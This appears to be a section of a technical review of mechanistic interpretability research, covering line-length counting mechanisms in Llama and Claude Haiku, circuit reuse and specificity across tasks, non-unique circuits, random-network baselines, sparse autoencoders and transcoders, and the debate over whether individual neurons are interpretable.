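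Some of the counting heads also attend to the symbols @@, which can mark a new starting point for counting in listings of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted @@ into the prompt about aluminium, these heads attended partly to the symbols instead of the previous line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted the next line break. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect.

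Their work also shows why top examples can be hard to interpret. They found dozens of learned features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could not tell what each one did by reading the passages where it was active. The differences became clear when they tested the features on text wrapped at many widths. Researchers could test Llama's heads on tables in the same way, by varying cell width.

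### Reuse within a model and recurrence across models

If Llama uses the same three heads for sentences and tables, changing those heads could affect both. Llama and Haiku share no components, so repairing Llama's heads would not change Haiku. Researchers can still use the similarity between the two models to decide what to look for in a new one.

| | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
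| Where it stores the target | "-word" or a closing delimiter | line-break tokens |
| What compares target and position | three heads in layer 18 | several sets of about three heads |
| How it computes the position | unknown | heads in the first two layers |
| What happens next | unknown | comparison with the next word's length |

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes that components of two models can correspond in function, position, the stage of training at which they form, interactions with other components, or geometry. The mechanisms in Llama and Haiku match fairly well in function, interactions and geometry. Their positions are also roughly similar, as the countdown heads are about a quarter of the way through Llama and the features that detect the end of a line are about a third of the way through Haiku. Neither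 study examined when the mechanism forms. Trott found that components can correspond in one way but not another. In 36 training runs of small Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token formed at similar times, but their positions varied considerably.

Some of the shared geometry is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In both models, the similarity between two lengths falls as the difference between them grows, then rises slightly. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation that packed many points into a few dimensions, so it may appear wherever a model stores a long range of values compactly. The periodic patterns in number vectors are also weak evidence, because Fu and colleagues found that they persisted after random numbers replaced those in a model's training text, as long as each number remained equally common.

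The match between keys and queries is more convincing, because packing alone would not align the curve for lengths with the curve for positions. But Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both studies and already knew what structure to look for in Llama.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the first part of the Haiku mechanism, the character count, in several families of open models. It found clear curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, but only a weak one in GPT-2. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Pythia-410M predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly and the larger GPT-2 XL only 19.7%. The count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 6 of most models, later than in Haiku. These results show that models often represent the position in a line. T-Tech did not look for boundary heads, so the results do not show whether the models compare that position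 with a target in the same way as Haiku.

Models also have a length signal that is closer to a running count than to a countdown. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, asked models to summarise sentences and predicted from the models' activations how many tokens they had generated. The attention output of the second layer was especially informative in Llama and Phi-3 models. Scaling a few units of that output changed the length of the summaries.

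Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used a linear readout of a model's activations to predict how many tokens remained in its reply. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, the readout was wrong by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for the best constant guess. Moving the activations along the readout's direction changed the average reply length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. They did not try random directions for comparison, or test whether the model normally uses this estimate. The prompts state no target length, so any estimate the model does use must come from something other than a number in the request.

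## A comparison of circuits across six tasks

Most of the evidence for reuse so far comes from tasks that researchers chose because they seemed related. If unrelated tasks share as many components as related ones, overlap between circuits is weak evidence that two tasks share an operation. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters.

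The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the Mary-and-John task, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. One set is about the colours of objects in a short passage, and the other two are easy and hard school science questions.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

For each task, Li and Subramani scored a model's components on 1,000 prompts with EAP-IG, and again with relevance patching. They took the highest-scoring 10% of components on each prompt as that prompt's circuit, and the components in at least half of the prompt circuits as the task's circuit. They did this for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and separately for single MLP neurons. They then zeroed each task circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

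Consistency, which they call reuse, is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity, as before, compares the damage from removing a task's circuit with that from removing a matching random set. The specificity gap is

(fall in accuracy on a task without its own circuit) − (average fall without each of the other five tasks' circuits)

As an invented example, suppose that removing a model's addition circuit lowers its accuracy on addition from 90% to 30%, a fall of 60 points. Removing the other five circuits one at a time lowers it by 50, 55, 58, 60 and 62 points, an average of 57. The gap is 3 points, so the addition circuit matters hardly more to addition than the circuits for logic or science do. If the other falls averaged 20 points, the gap would be 40.

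| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components recur across prompts, but removing another task's circuit reduces performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks but barely recur across prompts. This difference remained when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

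### How far to trust the contrast

The component circuits are very coarse. In Gemma 2 2B, 10% of the components is about 24, and EAP-IG's addition circuit consisted of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit included all 28 MLP blocks. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin a model's performance on any task, so the specificity gap would be close to zero even if some smaller part of the circuit were specific. The necessity scores have a related problem, because the random sets are drawn from outside the circuit, where too few MLP blocks remain to match the number in the circuit.

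Relevance patching selects fewer MLP blocks, but its component circuits have a necessity of only 0.11, so they matter little more than random parts and cannot be very specific. The gap averaged 5.4 points across models, but it was about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

Addition was the only one of the six tasks with components clearly specific to it. Li and Subramani identified the components that appeared in the circuit for every prompt in a task, then compared tasks in pairs and removed only the components that one task had and the other lacked. Removing the components exclusive to addition reduced the models' accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. The addition result is consistent with the dedicated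 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found, although they studied a different Llama model.

Neuron circuits have low consistency, but EAP-IG does not select neurons at random. If it did, each neuron would appear in about 10% of the prompt circuits, and practically none would appear in half. In Gemma 2 2B, a prompt's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, and an average of about 2,200 neurons per task appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. Li and Subramani removed these recurring neurons to measure specificity. A neuron circuit therefore seems to have a small set of neurons that recur and are specific, and a much larger remainder that changes with the prompt.

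The Mary-and-John task is an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. One likely reason is that neuron circuits contain no attention heads, which determine the name in GPT-2. Li and Subramani also repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts did not affect accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring features for each prompt made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They infer that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ between prompts.

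On the other tasks, features behaved much like neurons. Their average specificity gap was 28% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 30% for neurons. Their average consistency was somewhat higher, at 17% compared with 9%, mainly because of addition.

High consistency also doesn't show that a model has learned a task. Li and Subramani followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through training and counted only components that appeared in at least 95% of prompt circuits. Consistency was highest, at 44% to 67%, during the first 32 billion tokens of training, when the model was still guessing on most of the tasks. Consistency declined after that.

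### When two methods find different circuits

Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The component circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks. If every circuit had 50 components, these figures would correspond to about 19 and 36 shared components.

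Part of the reason is that EAP-IG selects so many MLP blocks that the circuits for two tasks can differ only a little. The two methods also estimate slightly different things. Li and Subramani used relevance patching to estimate the effect of putting clean activations into a corrupted run, whereas EAP-IG averages over blends of the two prompts. Patching in different directions can pick out different components, as in the earlier example of two heads.

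Among neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.16, but circuits for different tasks usually had almost no overlap, so the task matters more than the method at that level. The overlap between two component circuits depends on the method as well as the model, so a comparison should at least use the same method for both.

### Why unrelated tasks share components

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Head 4.10 attends mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task. Head 15.18 attends to the tokens that matter for the task, such as the digits in an addition or the names in a sentence, and head 9.21 attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

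Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks may do work that every task needs, such as converting tokens into a more useful form or retrieving stored knowledge. If so, overlap between the circuits for related tasks is informative only if it exceeds the overlap between those for unrelated tasks. The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found does exceed it, and Lan and colleagues also compared their circuits with one for an unrelated task. The string-editing study has no such comparison, so much of the overlap there could come from MLP blocks that every task uses.

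Whole components may also be too coarse a unit for measuring reuse. An MLP block in these models has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 neurons, and two tasks could use the same block without sharing any neurons. With superposition, two tasks could also use the same attention head but rely on different features within it. Overlap in heads would then overstate reuse, including in GPT-2. The attention experiment by Merullo and colleagues avoids this problem because it does not rely on overlap.

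Alternatively, the overlap may be real reuse. A model might apply one way of finding relevant words to many kinds of problem, which could help it generalise. Heads 15.18 and 9.21 are plausible candidates for such reuse. But an operation that all six tasks need would still not count as a subroutine, because nobody could alter it safely.

The sharp fall in overlap from components to neurons fits the coarse-unit explanation best, although MLP blocks could also be infrastructure. Prompt format probably does not explain all of the specificity among neurons. The colour and science questions are all multiple-choice, yet the neuron circuits for colour overlapped with those for science by at most 0.19. The circuits for the two sets of science questions, which come from one source, overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. The study lacks a pair of tasks that look different but need the same operation, like the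 sums and calendar questions that Feucht and colleagues used. Such a pair would show whether neuron circuits that are specific to their tasks can still overlap when the tasks share an operation.

### Datasets that mix mechanisms

Neurons might also fail to recur because a model handles different prompts for the same task in different ways. Researchers could miss this because they normally average scores over a dataset and extract one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks. One was addition. In the other, the prompt states which object is in which box, and the model must name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness on each task.

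| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 15% were also in only the addition circuit, 55% were in only the box circuit, 28% were in both and 2% were in neither. This suggests that the model does not use one mechanism for both tasks, which would be easy to miss from the last row alone.

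Rai and colleagues then looked for mixtures within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as the Mary-and-John sentence with three people instead of two, or the box question asked about a different box. For each pair of variants, they tested in both directions whether one variant's circuit was about as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

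These totals mainly reflect the box task, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Transfer in one direction is also ambiguous, because one variant may need everything the other needs plus something more. But only 3 of the 21 Mary-and-John pairs transferred in both directions, which may help explain why the original circuit's faithfulness varied so much between prompts when Miller and colleagues tested it. All nine pairs of variants for completing a repeated sequence transferred both ways, so some tasks may have a single mechanism.

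The proposed remedy is to group prompts with similar attribution scores before searching for circuits. In GPT-2, this separated the Mary-and-John prompts from the repeated sequences without labels. It also separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had not transferred in either direction. The resulting circuits matched different variants clearly in four of those pairs and weakly in a fifth, while circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. In these tests, Rai and colleagues also gave the algorithm the number of variants, which a researcher with a new dataset would not know.

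Li and Subramani's rule that a component must appear in at least half of the prompt circuits has a related weakness. If a model used one mechanism for a third of the prompts, the rule would discard every component that belonged only to that mechanism.

### Convincing results from random networks

An interpretability method can also give a plausible result for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans linked activity in a dead salmon to human emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

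The paper's counterpart to the salmon is a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on its activations could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones with better-than-chance accuracy. The classifier can do this even if the network does not process sentiment, because random weights still give different words different vectors, and the classifier can learn which ones tend to appear in favourable reviews.

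The proposed safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01, if none matches the trained network, and about 0.10 if nine do. When the researchers ran this test for sentiment in BERT, every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The researchers also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies, even though these copies kept the trained word vectors, which already contained much of the information.

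These results do not undermine the evidence for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, because Tigges and colleagues changed the models' answers by patching that direction and found that random directions had almost no effect. The results cast more doubt on evidence that comes only from a classifier. Causal methods can also mislead. The paper cites work in which they produced explanations for random networks, and Lepori and colleagues had similar trouble with some of their learned masks.

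### Several circuits for one task

The usual criteria may not pick out a single circuit, even for one trained network and one task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical operation such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

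Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only in parts that have no effect, so the count exaggerates the number of distinct mechanisms. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. The median number of interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search left out the largest circuits.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models. They also found fewer explanations when they trained one network to compute several logical functions, up to about four. A language model has to do far more, which might limit the number of alternative explanations. However, they found 3,209 perfect circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should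 show why.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found several circuits for one task in GPT-2. They trained a mask to find a circuit for the Mary-and-John task, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. With everything else set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt.

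Each of the two circuits can do the task in isolation, but the experiments do not show that the intact model uses them as separate mechanisms. Chen and colleagues argue that the circuits are not backups like the spare name movers, because both exist in the model's normal operation. Their ablations make this hard to accept as it stands. Removing the first circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. So the second circuit can do the task alone, but not alongside the rest of the model once the first circuit is removed.

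The scoring rule also allows different circuits to succeed. A circuit only had to score one name above another, which is much easier than matching the model's logits. Chen and colleagues tested this with another mask-training method. For the Mary-and-John task, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 when the search rewarded only the right choice, and 0.34 when it had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution. A stricter definition of the behaviour therefore narrows the range of circuits but does not produce a unique one.

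Twenty runs with the overlap penalty had only 11 edges in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one run. A circuit made of just those 11 edges was correct more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues reduced it to three edges, which connect the token vectors to the first MLP block, that block to head 10.7, and the head to the output. The three-edge circuit was correct 86.7% of the time.

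The circuit may work by a crude kind of counting. It supplies only the content that head 10.7 copies, so the head cannot use the text to decide where to attend. If the head attends equally to every position, it picks up "John" twice and "Mary" once. Since it normally lowers the logits of the words it attends to, it would lower "John" more and leave "Mary" with the higher logit. Wang and colleagues found that the same head works against the right name in the intact model, so the three edges probably produce the answer in a different way than the full model does. The full model still seems to depend on these edges in some way, since removing any two lowered its accuracy to about 31%, although removing any one had almost no effect.

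When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges, the search failed on the full dataset but succeeded when they split the prompts by name order and searched each group separately. Whether a component looks essential can therefore depend on which prompts the researcher treats as one task, as the mixed datasets also suggest.

Chen and colleagues explain the many circuits partly mathematically. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, then many of the enormous number of possible sets of edges will add up to nearly the same total. Small differences don't change the answer as long as the right name remains ahead. Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one of many ways the model can perform the task, and they object only to calling it the mechanism, not to circuit discovery itself.

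Standard search methods are unstable too, even without a penalty on overlap. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from ACDC by changing the arbitrary order in which it tested the heads within a layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces some of this instability to the prompts. Components' effects vary from prompt to prompt even when researchers measure them exactly, and a cutoff can turn small changes in the average effect into a different circuit. The paper's stability measures count every edge equally, so they may miss a stable core of important edges. The 11 edges that Chen and colleagues found in all twenty circuits could be part of such a core.

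### Choosing between explanations

Better experiments can sometimes rule out alternative circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a system that copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A alone and B alone are both perfectly faithful circuits, and they are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the system outputs 1, but a circuit consisting only of B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes matches the system. These interventions are easy to choose because the researcher already knows about both routes, but in a language model, finding the right interventions is much of the difficulty.

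Méloux and colleagues also argue that researchers who believe a network implements one particular algorithm may be right, but still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives. Others accept several explanations if each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it, and Méloux and colleagues consider this practical view reasonable. For someone who wants to repair a model, though, two circuits that predict the same answers are not interchangeable if changing only one of them works.

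In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. The first is that the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. The second is that, once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the original model's. The third is that removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

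| Circuit | Matches the model | Contains all relevant information | No unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary-and-John task | fail | fail | fail |
| Years task | fail | fail | fail |

These tests are demanding. A circuit that scores slightly but consistently below the model fails the first, even if it reproduces most of the behaviour. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits with random ones, and concluded that the circuits from trained models were far from random. For two of these circuits, removing 20% of the edges hardly affected how well they approximated the model.

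## Which parts to count: neurons, learned features and models trained to be sparse

In the comparison across six tasks, circuits made of whole components recurred from prompt to prompt but were not specific, while circuits made of single neurons were specific but barely recurred. Whether a model seems to contain subroutines therefore depends partly on what researchers count as a part. The choice also affects a circuit's size. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from entries of an MLP block's output vector were about 100 times as large as circuits built from its neurons, even though only one matrix multiplication separates the neurons from the output vector.

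They suspect this happens because the block's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. The second matrix then mixes the neurons, and nothing pushes individual entries of the output vector to be meaningful.

Many researchers think that individual neurons also mix too many functions to be useful units, so they learn new units from the model's activations. Others now argue that neurons are good enough. A third group trains models with so few connections that their circuits are easy to read.

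### Rewriting activations as features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature values:

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

Here W, b and c are learned, and g usually replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by giving each feature a direction dᵢ and adding the directions up:

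x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the network for using many features at once.

Suppose a model uses superposition to store three features in a vector with two entries, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An encoder could multiply the vector by each direction. For x = (−1, 1.74), the products are about −1, 2 and −1. Only the second is positive, so only the second feature is active, with a value of 2, and the decoder rebuilds x almost exactly. But if the first two features are both present with a value of 1, then x = (0.5, 0.87) and the products are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), which is half of the original vector. Real autoencoders are much larger and more carefully trained, but they also fail to rebuild part of their input.

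Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from these features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They write each activation as x̂ + ε, where ε is the part that the autoencoder missed. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged while turning every feature into a node. If a feature has the value f on the clean prompt and f′ on the corrupted one, its score is

(f − f′) · (1/n) Σₖ ∂L/∂f, with the feature set to f′ + (k/n)(f − f′), for k = 1, …, n

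EAP-IG also averages gradients in this way, but it blends the token vectors instead of changing only the feature's own value, as this method does. The circuit consists of the highest-scoring features and any error vectors ε that score highly enough, although nobody knows how to interpret an error vector. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that such circuits need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour.

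Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), use transcoders instead. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features replace the block's computation rather than only describe a vector. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later layers.

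To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. Every route between two features is then linear, and the weight of an edge is the earlier feature's activation times a constant. If the activation is 2 and the constant is 0.3, the edge adds 0.6 to the later feature's input. Error nodes add whatever the transcoder missed, so the graph's totals match what the model computed on that prompt.

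Lindsey and colleagues used this method to find the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Dallas, for Texas and for saying "Austin", which suggests the model works out the state before naming the capital.

An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it can show what a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Gao and colleagues also note that the connections between features are noisy when calculated for all prompts at once, so researchers have to trace each prompt separately. Anyone looking for subroutines must therefore compare many graphs to find out whether two tasks share a part.

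Error terms can also hide how much the features miss. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the residual stream at one layer with the rebuilt vectors would usually make the model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Circuits need autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. The estimate is a rough extrapolation about the autoencoders of 2024, and later ones may do better. But Bushnaq's explanation of why people overlooked the problem still applies. Researchers reported the increase in prediction error on a linear scale, where going from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first change undoes much more training.

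### Circuits made of plain neurons

Circuits of neurons have no error terms, since neurons are already part of the model. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B. They used the subject-verb agreement benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which has four sentence patterns. In the simplest, "The parents" is followed by "are". A harder one is "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers".

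For each pattern, they scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. They measured the circuit's faithfulness with everything else set to its average activation, where the ideal score is 1. They then measured how much of the logit difference remained without the circuit, where the ideal score is 0.

With integrated gradients, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than features did. With relevance patching, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly ideal scores on both tests, which matched the features for the same MLP blocks. Relevance patching helped neurons more than it helped features, so part of the features' earlier advantage came from the scoring method. Neurons also did well when the researchers scored them without corrupted prompts.

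These circuits leave out attention. The heads ran normally throughout, although something has to carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The connections between neurons are also much less compact than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. The benchmark also averages over sentences with nearly the same structure, so it does not address Li and Subramani's finding that most neurons in a circuit change with the prompt.

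Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, each responsible for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top five predictions. From these they picked 23 with informative descriptions, which an earlier project had generated automatically, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Example of a neuron's description |
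|---|---|
| Capital | Washington, D.C. |
| State | statehood |
| Dallas | various places in Texas |
| Texas | Texas |
| Say a capital | "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say "Austin" | words ending in "un" |

In every group except "state", multiplying the neurons' activations by a constant could change the model's top prediction. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 similar questions. Changing it alone made the model answer most of them with the state instead of its capital.

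The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had already found in Haiku, a different model, using different units. But Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for, and the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of those the method selected. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Did researchers overestimate superposition?

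A circuit of 200 neurons is readable only if the neurons themselves make sense. The main argument that they don't comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022), which noted that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to correspond to clean features. If superposition is the reason, a neuron's various meanings have nothing in common. They share a neuron because they seldom interfere with one another, and training could have produced many other combinations.

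However, a neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could have enough room for all its features but store them along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features even though the features were perfectly separate.

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks that the field misread its early evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he reconsiders the image classifier InceptionV1, where he and Olah had seen a car feature spread into neurons for dogs. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads it. He also now thinks that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor*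 (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, whereas he had found almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader categories rather than mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a single neuron for all cars in a small version became several neurons for particular cars in larger ones. This is good evidence against superposition in that classifier, because under superposition a model with too few neurons should mix unrelated things arbitrarily.

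Neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "neuron pole". He estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He explains most of the apparent mixtures as generalisation. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata describes the audits behind these estimates as preliminary and warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

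A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic measurements. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts on every token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

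They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it was useful. Using the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom mentions, say, Colorado. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

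The 92.2% figure depends on which neurons one counts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. If one includes the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. If one ranks all the neurons together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same rise in error.

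inneratom-ai then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but a larger number of them:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
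| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

With numbers this large, reading every neuron a large model uses on a single token would be an enormous job, though the numbers are not evidence that individual neurons are hard to interpret. The numbers are much larger than the 200 in the agreement circuits because they cover everything the model needs to predict ordinary text, not just the choice between "is" and "are".

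The router may also make neurons look more selective by sending each expert only a narrow range of text, which gives its neurons fewer chances to respond to unrelated things. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted tokens into groups with k-means clustering, and neurons looked almost as selective within those groups as within the tokens the router had sent them. inneratom-ai has not yet run this test on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

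Another objection concerns the texts on which researchers test neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a description is most valuable if it predicts what happens in unfamiliar situations. Its proposed tests include nonsense text, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around the model's safety training.

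In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found partial support for Goodfire's view by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't fully test the 90% estimate, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

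*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons with trained tools. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which suggests that some useful information is easier to read from a combination of neurons than from any one of them. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

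Cammarata accepts that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. They clearly matter in Llama's addition mechanism, where no single neuron in the period-5 group gives the answer. Some superposition also remains even when neurons are legible. A block in Llama-3.1-8B has over 14,000 neurons that write to a residual stream with 4,096 entries, so their output directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

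*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw no reason to change the overall picture. Cammarata has said that some people took his claims too far.

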